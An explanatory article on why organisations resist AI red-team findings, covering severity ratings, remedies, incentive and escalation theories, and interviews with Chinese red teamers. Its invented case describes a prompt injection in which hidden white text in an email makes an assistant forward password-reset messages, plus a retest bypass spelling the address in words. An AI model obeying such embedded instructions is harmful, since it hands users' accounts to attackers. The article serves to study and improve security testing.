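# Organisational resistance to AI security testing: schedule pressure, late red teaming and security culture

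## How red teaming fits into an AI release

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws before anyone else does. Armies used it first, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do it before they release a model or product. The attackers often find a flaw that would delay the release, and the organisation must then choose between keeping the release date and fixing the flaw first. Sometimes it plays the flaw down, postpones the repair or ends the test.

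*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

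A red team is the group that attacks. The *red team* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a duty that people tend to forget: the team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. The defenders, called the blue team, protect the system and repair what the red team finds. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry gives "blue team" a second meaning, a group that reviews a customer's network, often before any red team arrives. A penetration test is a smaller exercise in which security experts try to break into a product within a limited time and then write a report. NIST's *penetration testing* entry says the testers typically work "under specific constraints", so whoever sets the constraints has some influence over what the testers can find.

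AI companies test for two kinds of harm. In security testing, testers look for ways an attacker could turn the system against its owner or users, for instance by stealing data. In safety testing of a model's behaviour, they look for harm in what the model writes or does, which can occur without an attacker. Specialists define the distinction differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) bases it on the direction of harm, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from the world. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases it on intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

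The two definitions lead to different labels when a user tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. Lin and colleagues count that as a security failure because someone attacked the chatbot. Under Khlaaf's definition it looks like a safety failure, because the harm goes from the system to the outside world. Microsoft's red team classifies failures by their result, putting harmful content under safety and stolen data under security. The label matters inside a company because different groups may be responsible for the two kinds of flaw and grade them on different scales. An attack that only alters the model's output gets no grade in Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws and goes to a separate content review.

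"AI red teaming" has no settled meaning. Practitioners quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) describe it variously as simulated hacking and as work like a security guard's, keeping harmful material away from users. Many companies now use one model to generate attacks and another to judge the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking, which is the scoring of models on a fixed set of tests.

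### One invented finding

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing an assistant that reads and summarises a customer's email and can send messages. The red team has only just started. This is late testing, which starts when the product is built or about to be released. The company is also under schedule pressure, meaning the release date leaves less time than the work needs.

A tester sends a trial account an email with an instruction in white type below the visible message. The instruction is to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address. When the user asks the AI assistant for a summary of the morning's mail, it writes the summary and also forwards the messages. Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which a model processes text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack on an email assistant, in which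 hidden text makes it output a malicious link.

The red team chose the attack within a scope that the product's managers had agreed, and paid for the search from its own budget. The version of the model it attacked also matters. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in its training. Before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early access leaves time for repairs, but it also makes it easy for managers to reply that the version on sale will behave differently. They can say so even more easily when testers work without the product's protections, as some outside testers do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes cybersecurity and biosafety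 testers who tried models both with and without safety measures.

Once the tester has written up the discovery, it becomes a finding, which is a flaw that a test has shown, reported with evidence and an estimate of its severity. The tester's report gives the text of the email and a success rate of 9 attempts out of 30. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that conventional security flaws usually repeat on demand, whereas a prompt that draws a harmful answer from a generative model may work only some of the time, for reasons nobody can fully explain. The tester decides what the report contains, and a developer then has to spend hours reproducing the attack. Outside testers have less control over who else reads their work; OpenAI's contracts require them to get its written approval before publishing.

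Someone then has to rate the flaw's severity. *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) shows how much these ratings can vary, using an older Microsoft scheme that averaged five scores from 1 to 10. In its made-up example, a developer scores a database flaw 5 for damage, 10 for reproducibility, 2 for ease of attack, 1 for users affected and 1 for ease of discovery, an average of 3.8. A tester scores the same flaw 10 in every category, and gives the same reason as the developer for the damage score. Sullivan thinks the product would probably have shipped with the flaw if the developer had filed it first.

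Microsoft replaced the averages with a "bug bar", a table where the person filing a flaw looks up its grade by type and circumstances. Sullivan's version for project-tracking software lets a team raise the grade but never lower it. The grade does not depend on how close the release is, because an attacker will exploit the flaw regardless of when the company found it.

A table like this narrows the argument but doesn't end it. In Microsoft's table for AI systems, a prompt injection that takes another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the attack requires at least one click. In the invented case, the product manager says that asking for a summary counts as an interaction. The security team replies that the product's purpose is to summarise mail. Under this company's rules, a Critical flaw blocks the release and an Important one must be repaired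 within ninety days, so the grade affects the launch date. The security team has the final word on the grade. The flaw has taken only some hours of work so far, but the grade largely determines who will bear its consequences.

### Choosing a remedy

Remediation means removing a flaw or limiting the harm it can do. NIST's glossary partly separates the two. One of its definitions of *remediation* is neutralising or eliminating a vulnerability, while its entry for *mitigation* includes even a temporary reduction of the vulnerability's impact. Most of the available remedies for flaws in AI models are closer to mitigation.

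The product team makes the choice. At Microsoft, the AI red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to deal with them. Repairs therefore come out of the product team's budget and schedule, not the red team's, and take money and time from features the product team had already promised. The options for the invented assistant might look like this, though the times are rough guesses.

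| Remedy | Time | Who bears the cost | What stays unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming or outgoing text | Days | Users whose harmless messages it blocks | Attacks in a form the filter does not recognise |
| Changed instruction to the model | Hours | Almost nobody | The model may still follow hidden text |
| Less access to tools | Days | Customers, who lose a function | False summaries, and misuse of any tools that remain |
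| Further training | Weeks | The model team and the launch date | A lower success rate for attackers, above zero |
| Redesign | Months | The whole project | Flaws in the new design |

Filters and instruction changes are quick fixes because they leave the model itself unchanged. A filter is a separate program that blocks text if it matches a pattern or a classifier flags it as an attack. An instruction change edits the standing text that the model receives before each conversation, for example by telling it to ignore commands inside emails. But the model receives the new instruction and the attacker's commands in the same stream of text. Language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are processing, so the model may still follow the attacker's commands. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can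 produce any output.

Restricting what an AI system can access limits the harm it can do without fixing the model's weakness. For AI systems that leak passwords, Microsoft recommends scanning the output for credentials and also giving the system no access to secrets in the first place. Removing access leaves no password to leak, so it doesn't depend on a scanner recognising every form in which the model might write one. But restricting access may also remove a feature the company advertised, such as an email assistant's ability to send email.

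Further training takes a long time because it produces a new checkpoint, and the earlier test results then apply to a model that the company no longer plans to sell. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a material change in capabilities through further training can require a fresh risk assessment. Training also makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model gives an output any probability above zero, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and hoped to train further from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

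In a redesign, the company might split the assistant so that the part that reads mail cannot send it, and text from strangers never reaches the part that can. Few published figures exist for such work, and the closest come from OpenAI's rebuilding of its research environments after a security incident in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant delays to research, a significant number of workloads on hold until their environments were ready, and monitoring that added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. Because this was research infrastructure, the figures are a weak guide to an email product, but they show how much a deep remedy can slow work and increase computing needs.

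Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component through which a malicious file could reach internal resources. The developers removed the flaw by installing the secure version of the component, which they also isolated. Prompt injection has no equivalent update, so a team that wants to close a prompt injection finding has to accept some remaining risk.

### Retest and release

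The invented company picks a filter and a changed instruction. In the retest the original email fails 30 times out of 30, but a version that spells out the outside address in words succeeds 4 times. Retests exist to catch this. Lin and colleagues warn that a repair can itself open a subtler way round, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that without tracking, repair and verification red teaming is merely "performative". The red team decides whether to close the finding, and each further round comes out of the schedule. (Repairs made late may also cost more in themselves, a long-standing claim about software that project records can test.)

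A release gate is a decision point that a product must pass before it goes further. For ordinary code, the gate can be nearly mechanical. Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview* says developers must fix the issues that automated tools find before a new build can pass security review. For a large AI model, senior people judge whether it passes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The committee has formally requested a delay twice, according to its chair's court testimony, as quoted by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). A model may have to pass more than one gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before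 public release.

A model can pass a release gate with problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed and that it discovered only during limited internal use. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

The invented company loses some weeks of sales if its leaders hold the assistant back, but if they release it and a criminal sends the email, customers who had no say at any step lose their accounts.

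### Resistance and reasonable refusal

Organisational resistance is conduct that keeps a plan or product unchanged when a finding calls for change. An observer can see it in several forms, all of which could occur in the invented case:

- Disputing severity. The manager wins the argument about the click, and Critical becomes Important.
- Narrowing the scope. Managers rule that hidden text in attachments falls outside the test.
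- Postponing the fix. The repair moves to the first update after launch, and later to the second.
- Accepting the risk. A director signs a statement that the company will live with the flaw.
- Stopping the test. The red team loses its trial accounts with half its attacks untried.

Any of these can also be the right decision. NIST's *risk response* entry lists accepting a risk as an option, along with avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. The tester may have attacked a function that will never ship, or the fix may put more users at risk than the flaw does. Some flaws are minor. Microsoft's table, for example, puts the extraction of a model's standing instructions out of scope.

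Even a missed deadline can be legitimate. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* says it is unreasonable to expect full compliance with security policy at all times, and allows temporary exceptions for business priorities and limited resources. A team that wants an exception must write down the reason, any short-term protection, a repair plan and an expiry date, and a manager senior enough for the risk must approve it. Such exceptions are compatible with Sullivan's rule that nearness to release should not influence whether a team fixes a security flaw, if the release schedule can affect when the team fixes the flaw but never how serious the flaw is said to be.

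An unfixed flaw is weak evidence of resistance on its own. A reviewer can learn more from the records by checking whether someone with authority accepted the risk, whether the stated reasons concern the flaw or only the launch date, whether the severity rating fell as the launch approached, and how often the exception has been renewed. A closed finding can also mislead, because a team can close the ticket with a filter that blocks only the tester's exact email, leaving the product as open to attack as before.

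### Security-positive culture

One proposed answer to resistance is a security-positive culture, in which people expect one another to raise and act on findings and nobody suffers for doing so. Majumdar and colleagues express a similar idea when they write of "blameless transparency" about blind spots and bad assumptions. Microsoft hopes that open discussion of exceptions will foster "a culture of honesty". Some companies also appoint security champions, members of development teams who promote security among their colleagues.

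Such efforts work if teams fix more flaws or suffer fewer incidents. Attitudes are far easier to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but they can improve without those outcomes improving. A developer on the email assistant may sincerely agree that security comes first and still choose the filter, because the launch is in three weeks and a redesign takes months.

If a programme gets people to speak up, the number of reported flaws should rise at first, which looks like failure on a chart. Counting serious incidents is also unreliable, because they are so rare that a year without one may be luck. A better measure is the share of findings at a given severity that a team fixes by the deadline with fixes that pass a retest, compared with the same share in similar teams without the programme. Managers would also have to keep the severity scale unchanged during the comparison, since a team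 can raise its score by rating its flaws as less severe.

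## Theories of why findings are resisted

A manager can release a product with a known flaw without being careless or dishonest. An economist would ask who loses from the delay and who loses from the harm, and a psychologist would ask what the manager has already committed to. Management researchers have studied deadlines and overwork, and sociologists have studied why companies set up the testing. These explanations matter in practice because each calls for a different remedy.

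### Divided incentives

Security work earns no revenue. As Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Incentivization*, it costs money and prevents losses but leaves the product looking the same. They cite game-theoretic work in which companies may have no natural reason to invest in security if customers won't pay more for a safer product. A similar problem arises inside a company when the person who decides on a repair pays for it but would suffer little of the harm it prevents.

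Suppose fixing the email assistant would delay its launch, costing the company $2 million. The flaw has a 5% chance of causing the company $50 million in harm, and the fix would eliminate that risk. The expected harm is $2.5 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the company should delay.

The product manager's targets depend on the launch date, so the manager bears the whole $2 million cost of the delay. If an attack came, the legal department and other products would absorb most of the loss, leaving the manager with a fifth of it. A fifth of $2.5 million is only $0.5 million, so the manager ships. This is the wrong choice for the company, even though the manager has judged the flaw correctly.

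The manager delays only if the cost of delay is less than the probability of the harm × its size × the manager's share of it. With these figures, the company should delay for any flaw with more than a 4% chance of causing the harm (2 ÷ 50), but the manager delays only above 20% (2 ÷ 10). The manager therefore releases the product with flaws that fall between the two thresholds, against the company's interest.

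The company could change the manager's incentives. A manager who bore the full $2 million cost of delay would delay only if they also bore more than 80% of the $2.5 million harm. It may be easier to reduce the manager's share of the delay cost. If the company charged only a fifth of it to the manager's targets, the manager would compare $0.4 million in delay costs with $0.5 million in harm, and would delay. Rass and colleagues tried another change to incentives, rewarding student developers for more secure code.

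Timing can have the same effect. If the red team had found the flaw while the assistant was still being designed, the fix might have cost $0.4 million, and the manager would have made it even with the same incentives and beliefs about the risk.

Persuasion works if the manager comes to believe the probability is above 20%. The true figure here is 5%, so the tester would have to exaggerate more than fourfold. Honest persuasion helps only when the manager has underestimated the probability, for instance by believing it is 5% when it is 30%.

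The company could also give someone else the authority to decide. An executive who answers for both the launch and the losses would compare the $2 million cost of delay with the $2.5 million expected harm, and delay. A head of security who answers only for losses would be a poor choice, because they would hold up the launch over a flaw with an expected harm of $50,000.

The $50 million covers only the company's own losses. Suppose customers would lose another $50 million that they could never recover, and that the delay cost $3 million. The executive would ship, because the delay would cost more than the company's expected loss of $2.5 million, even though the total expected loss is $5 million. Changing incentives inside the company won't correct this unless a court, regulator or other outside party makes the company pay for its customers' losses. The difference between the company's losses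 and the total could be large for AI models, because much of the harm that safety testers look for falls on people outside the company.

### Escalation of commitment

Suppose a company has spent $30 million on an AI assistant. That money is gone whether or not the company delays the launch, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But people tend to put more into a failing course of action after bad news, especially if they chose it themselves. This tendency is called escalation of commitment.

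Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, gave 240 business students a role-playing exercise in which a company with falling income could put extra money into either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made that choice themselves, while others read that someone else had made it. They then saw how both product lines had performed over five years and divided a second sum between the two lines. Students gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

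In the email example, delaying would also require the manager to admit that the design was a mistake. If the manager would pay $1 million to avoid that, the total cost of delay is $3 million, against $2.5 million in harm from shipping, so even a manager who bore all the harm would ship. Better incentives would then not delay the release, but replacing the manager might.

Later experiments have given the effect mixed support. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people. Personal responsibility made no detectable difference, and participants put more money into the line that had done well. Staw had his students justify their first choice in writing, which might have tied them more closely to it, but the researchers dropped this step. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies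 Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and one other mixed result.

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined real commercial loans and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders avoided these interventions by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then committed more to that borrower. A software company could create the same problem by sending every Critical flaw to a senior executive, since a product team that wanted to keep the decision would have a reason to argue for a rating of Important.

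Making people answer for their decisions is another proposed remedy, but it has weaker support. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate an experiment on it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. The replication failed even though they copied the original materials as closely as they could.

Escalation fits AI releases only loosely. A company spends heavily on training a model before anyone can test the finished version, so it has a lot of past spending to defend. But most findings call for a delay or a safeguard, while Staw's students had to decide whether to keep funding a failure. Continuing can also be sensible late in a project. If finishing the assistant costs $1 million and it will earn $10 million, the company should finish it regardless of what it has already spent.

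### Shortcuts under deadlines

Developers sometimes know about a flaw before any tester finds it. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was late with software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but by then their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than installing the software late would have.

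Robert Austin of Harvard Business School built a game-theoretic model of how developers choose whether to take shortcuts under deadline pressure. His paper *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) concludes that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model in full and tests it.

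Two developers work for a manager who can't see shortcuts in their code. Each has a probability p of getting an impossible deadline, and neither knows the other's deadline. A developer with an impossible deadline can report the delay or take a shortcut and finish on time. Reporting carries a career penalty C if the other developer is on time. If one developer takes a shortcut, poor quality damages the company's image and both suffer a penalty Q1. If both take shortcuts, each suffers a larger penalty Q2. C is the largest of the three penalties.

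Consider a developer with an impossible deadline who expects the other to be honest. A shortcut costs Q1 for certain. Reporting the delay costs C only if the other developer has a realistic deadline, which has a probability of 1 − p. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × C ≤ Q1, or p ≥ 1 − Q1/C.

Basten and colleagues set Q1 at 2 and C at 4, which puts the threshold at 0.5, so the developer reports only when more than half of deadlines are impossible. If 40% are impossible, reporting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the developer takes the shortcut, which has a loss of 2. If 60% are impossible, the expected loss from reporting is only 1.6, because being late does little damage to a career when most colleagues are late too.

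Austin argues that adding slack to a schedule doesn't always protect quality. Slack makes impossible deadlines rarer, but it also makes missing a deadline more embarrassing. According to INFORMS, he advises managers to plan with generous estimates and give developers separate, tougher targets that few of them regularly meet.

Taking shortcuts is also a stable outcome in the model, however common impossible deadlines are. A developer who expects the other to take shortcuts does better by taking them too, because an honest developer would always be the only one late. Above the threshold, the pair could therefore settle on either honesty or shortcuts. Austin assumes they settle on honesty because it leaves them both better off.

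Basten and colleagues ran two experiments with German students. In the first, 48 students chose between abstract options for money. Those given an impossible deadline reported the delay 25% of the time when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and 79% when 90% were. In the second, 124 students wrote simple web pages, and the corresponding figures were 43% and 60%.

The researchers read this as qualified support for the model, but more impossible deadlines mean more occasions for shortcuts. Students in the web-page experiment took 92 shortcuts in 352 rounds when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and 127 in the same number of rounds when 90% were. A manager who followed Austin's advice there would have had more flawed pages. In the first experiment, however, the total fell from 172 to 110 shortcuts per 576 rounds.

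The model explains how flaws enter a product better than it explains why a manager rejects a report about them. It does suggest why developers might dispute a finding that exposes their own shortcut. It also suggests that a team will resist a finding less in a company where launch dates often slip, because it won't be the only team running late. Basten and colleagues think the model suits traditional staged projects better than projects whose team members talk constantly. An AI company may combine the two, with close-knit teams whose work must pass a series of release gates.

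### How firefighting crowds out prevention

A manager may accept a finding but have nobody free to fix it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how a company gets into this position, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and oil.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on the hours people work and on how much each hour produces, which they call capability. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. A team that falls behind can skip that work to free up hours, and output rises immediately. Capability falls later, which puts the team further behind and leads it to skip more. They call this the capability trap. Recovery is slow because improvements take a few months to show results on simple machinery and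 can take several years in product development.

A security team could fall into the same trap by writing a new filter for every attack. Writing filters would take up the time it needed to separate the part of the assistant that reads mail from the part that sends it. The next red team would then find another version of the same flaw.

Repenning and Sterman also explain why managers don't notice. In their example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and applies pressure. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours of work and concludes that people had been slacking. When output later drops, the cause is months in the past, so the manager applies pressure again.

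Pressure also reduces what managers hear. Engineers at the companies in the study routinely hid serious design problems for fear of punishment. At one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club", because everyone concealed known defects and hoped that someone else's would come out first. Companies also promoted people who rescued late projects, and those people then tended to favour others like themselves. Nobody got credit for preventing a crisis, and red teams have the same difficulty because nobody sees the attacks they prevent.

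In the email example, the trap raises the cost of the fix. If the engineers who understand the assistant are busy repairing the previous release, the delay might cost $3 million, which would make shipping the right decision for the company as well as the manager. Each decision to ship can be correct on its own figures while the company's ability to make repairs gets steadily worse. A larger bonus for security won't help unless the engineers also have time to make repairs.

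This account rests on interviews, observation and company records. The simulations show that the feedback loops would cause a decline if they exist, but not how many companies are in the trap. Repenning and Sterman developed the model from two improvement programmes at one carmaker, and AI is not among the industries they list. The mechanism could plausibly apply at AI companies, because their engineers must also choose between today's repair and next year's.

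### Decoupling

Some companies set up a red team mainly because customers, investors or regulators expect one. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. Having a red team earns trust, but acting on its findings costs money, so a company may keep the team and do little about what it finds.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule that it doesn't follow. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. An organisation with means–ends decoupling tends to grow more complicated, reform itself endlessly and divert resources from its main goals.

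*Organization Matters*, an interview study of AI red teamers that describes organisational resistance, applies both ideas to AI testing. Companies have a reputational reason to keep red-team results private, and this secrecy makes it easier to adopt a safety policy without following it. Testing can also become a formality that uses resources without finding the risks that matter. A company might run every planned attack on the email assistant and fix every flaw they expose, yet leave users no safer because the plan omitted the attacks that criminals use.

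Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, isn't always deliberate, so an ignored red-team report doesn't prove bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. Companies under identical outside pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it.

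The closest evidence on AI concerns ethics staff at technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes workplaces where policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Ethics workers had little formal authority in companies that put products and performance metrics first. They relied on personal influence to get anything done, often at high personal risk. A red team can demonstrate a working attack, which gives it an advantage over ethics workers, but it also depends on influence if its findings can't stop a release.

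Better arguments about a flaw would do little in a decoupled company, because the finding may never reach the person who decides on the launch. A binding release gate might work if somebody outside the product team enforced it. In normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a known fault because it hasn't yet caused a disaster, whereas a decoupled company can ignore a flaw the first time anyone reports it.

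### When it is right to reject a finding

The company in the example should delay, but the advantage is only $0.5 million, so fairly small errors in the finding would reverse the decision.

The reported flaw could be a false alarm. If there is more than a 20% chance that it doesn't exist, the expected harm drops below $2 million and the company should ship. Rass and colleagues note that developers still have to rule out false alarms from automated security tools. When they checked their own scanners' output by hand, most but not all of the issues concerned security. They counted the others anyway, because poor code might become a security problem later. A red team that has made the assistant forward a password-reset message has much stronger evidence than a scanner does.

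An attack that works in testing may still be unrealistic, because the tester may have turned off the product's protections or used inside knowledge that few criminals would have. If the attack would cause $50 million of harm but its real probability is 2%, the expected harm is $1 million, half the cost of a $2 million delay.

Testers also have reasons to inflate severity. They don't bear the consequences of a delay, and their employer may judge them by how serious their findings are. In the example, only exaggeration persuades the manager, because he or she ignores any probability below 20%. But managers can learn to discount what testers tell them, so exaggerating one finding may lead them to dismiss a more important one later. A manager who divides every estimate by four will treat a true 40% risk as 10% and ship the product.

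The $2 million may not cover all the harm delay causes. Users have to wait for something useful, and the postponed release may contain repairs for older flaws. The fix may also achieve less than the example assumes. If it only halves the risk, it prevents $1.25 million of expected harm and isn't worth a $2 million delay.

The company may also have a cheaper option. Suppose a filter costs $0.1 million, causes no delay and halves the risk. Shipping with the filter has an expected cost of $1.35 million, against $2 million for delaying, so it is better for the company. The manager also prefers it, despite the divided incentives, because the manager's own expected cost is $0.35 million.

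A manager who wants to ship can raise one of these objections against almost any finding, since nobody knows the probability or the harm exactly. The difficulty of a repair, like the release date, can justify postponing it but has no bearing on the flaw's severity. If a product team disputes severity far more often when a flaw is hard to fix than when it is easy to fix, the difficulty is probably influencing its judgement.

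### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Late in a project, repairs cost more, the company has more past spending to defend, the deadline is closer and the staff are busier. A record of managers rejecting late findings would therefore fit nearly all of these explanations for resistance. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where one condition changes and the others stay the same.

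| Explanation | What should increase repairs | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Divided incentives | Charging security delays to a central budget | A new manager with the same targets |
| Escalation of commitment | A new manager with the same targets | Charging delays to a central budget |
| Shortcuts under deadlines | Less stigma for missing a date | A new manager, if lateness remains as embarrassing |
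| Firefighting | Protected time for prevention | A larger bonus with no extra time |
| Decoupling | A binding gate that outsiders enforce | More tests under the same rules |
| Weak findings | Retests under realistic conditions | Pressure to accept more findings |

A change of manager is a useful but ambiguous test, because the new manager neither chose the design nor has old shortcuts to hide. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the original developers still dispute findings about their own code after the new manager arrives. To test the effect of past spending, they could compare projects with the same repair cost and remaining work but different spending so far, since only escalation gives their teams a reason to respond differently.

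The speed of the response also helps to tell the theories apart. If incentives are the cause, a new bonus scheme should affect the next decision. If Repenning and Sterman are right, protected time for prevention should slow the team down at first and increase repairs only after some months. In a decoupled company, outside pressure should increase the number of tests but not the share of findings it repairs.

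Researchers would also have to follow up the findings that managers rejected. If testers gave each of 200 rejected flaws a 5% chance of causing serious harm, about ten should have caused it. If only one or two did, and the company could reliably detect attacks, the managers were probably right to discount the testers' estimates.

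## What red teamers and developers report

Companies rarely publish what happened to a red team's findings, so researchers rely mostly on interviews. They have asked AI red teamers, AI ethics staff and software engineers what happens when someone objects to a product. Interviewees describe orders to stop testing, threats of dismissal and many polite refusals. One group of researchers also followed a development team for a year after a penetration test. The team fixed nearly all the flaws it was told about but did not change how it worked.

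### Red teamers in China

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord and asked them to suggest others. Two early interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Some participants tested products inside technology companies, and two worked for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. The rest included engineers who doubled as red teamers, a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management and five university researchers.

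Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it happened after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. These counts add up to the 15 main interviews, but Ren and colleagues don't explain whether the groups overlap. None of the published quotations describes a red team that joined a project at the design stage.

Ren and colleagues argue that late findings are threatening because fixing a basic design flaw at that stage means rework and a missed deadline, so managers set unspoken limits on what testers may challenge. Three participants' stories support this argument to different degrees.

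A tester at an outsourcing firm, P7 in the paper, described a test in which pressure built from the start. By the fifth day, his boss had hinted that the red team should let the blue team win because this "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". The boss also implied that the testers shouldn't be too harsh. Defenders usually outnumbered attackers in these tests, and on one government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

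If red teamers held back on purpose, it would be hard to detect. Their report would describe a safe system, so nobody would have to dispute a severity rating or sign a statement accepting the risk. An auditor who later read the records would find nothing to question.

P8, a 22-year-old who also worked for an outsourcing firm, tested weather-prediction software. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The testers also produced false reports of weather disasters, with entertaining touches that made the leaders think the material could promote the product on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. Several of them told the testers that their approach was "unsustainable". According to P8, the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not repair it.

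This is the study's clearest case of managers stopping a test, but their order might have been reasonable. If the sensors were feeding real forecasts, pausing them could have put people in danger, and testers who have proved a flaw don't need to keep exploiting it. Ren and colleagues don't report whether the system was in use or what the company did about the backdoor. The company did act on the finding if it rebuilt the access controls after stopping the attacks.

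P11, an engineer who also worked as a red teamer, worked on an app for trying on makeup and clothes virtually. Her team simulated crowds of users flooding the servers, asked the AI tricky questions and tested the app on weak network connections. At first the results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put everyone under pressure. She mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

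The app's case is much milder. Much of the testing checked whether the app could handle heavy traffic, and by her own account, nobody asked P11 to hide anything. The app also had to meet the standard for release on Apple's store, so the director could not get it there just by winning an argument with the red team.

### Inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues count all three cases as organisational resistance. They describe two other dynamics that can weaken a test without anyone opposing a finding. In "inertia", a red team finds little in an unsafe system because of how the organisation arranged the work. In "mediocracy", a company accepts the findings but fixes only the worst problems, enough to avoid punishment.

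One source of inertia is closeness to the developers. P5 said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. In the invented email case, the developers might mention that they had trained the assistant to ignore white text. The testers would then spend a week on other ways of hiding text in an email and not think of putting the instruction in a calendar invitation.

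Managers can also narrow testing by asking for originality. P13, the crisis-management expert, recalled a manager who told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed it. But criminals can read about the same attacks, and an old one may still work because the fix was weak or a newer version of the model has lost it. Ren and colleagues found a related problem with published lists of attack types. Defenders who see a list in advance prepare for the attacks on it, which makes those attacks less productive and puts more pressure on testers to invent new ones.

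The evidence that closeness reduces creativity is weak. P5 was a university researcher and P13 an outsider invited to test a government system, so neither was describing the experience of an in-house red teamer. Inside knowledge also helps testers attack a model. P12, another university researcher, used algorithms that generate attack prompts but require access to a model's internals, and had to use other methods without it. A company would lose this advantage if it withheld inside knowledge from its testers to keep them creative.

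Ren and colleagues also use the term "inertia" for cases where experts stand in for users. P14's company invited psychologists to help build an AI therapy product, and the psychologists supplied standard questionnaires. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them these questionnaires, so the company shortened them. This case is a useful warning about testing without users, but it has little to do with reluctance to change, since the company noticed the problem and responded.

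The accounts of mediocracy are more concrete. P13's team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. P10 worked at a social media platform whose AI posts comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed only those words in their meetings, so a harmful comment that used none of them would have been outside their task.

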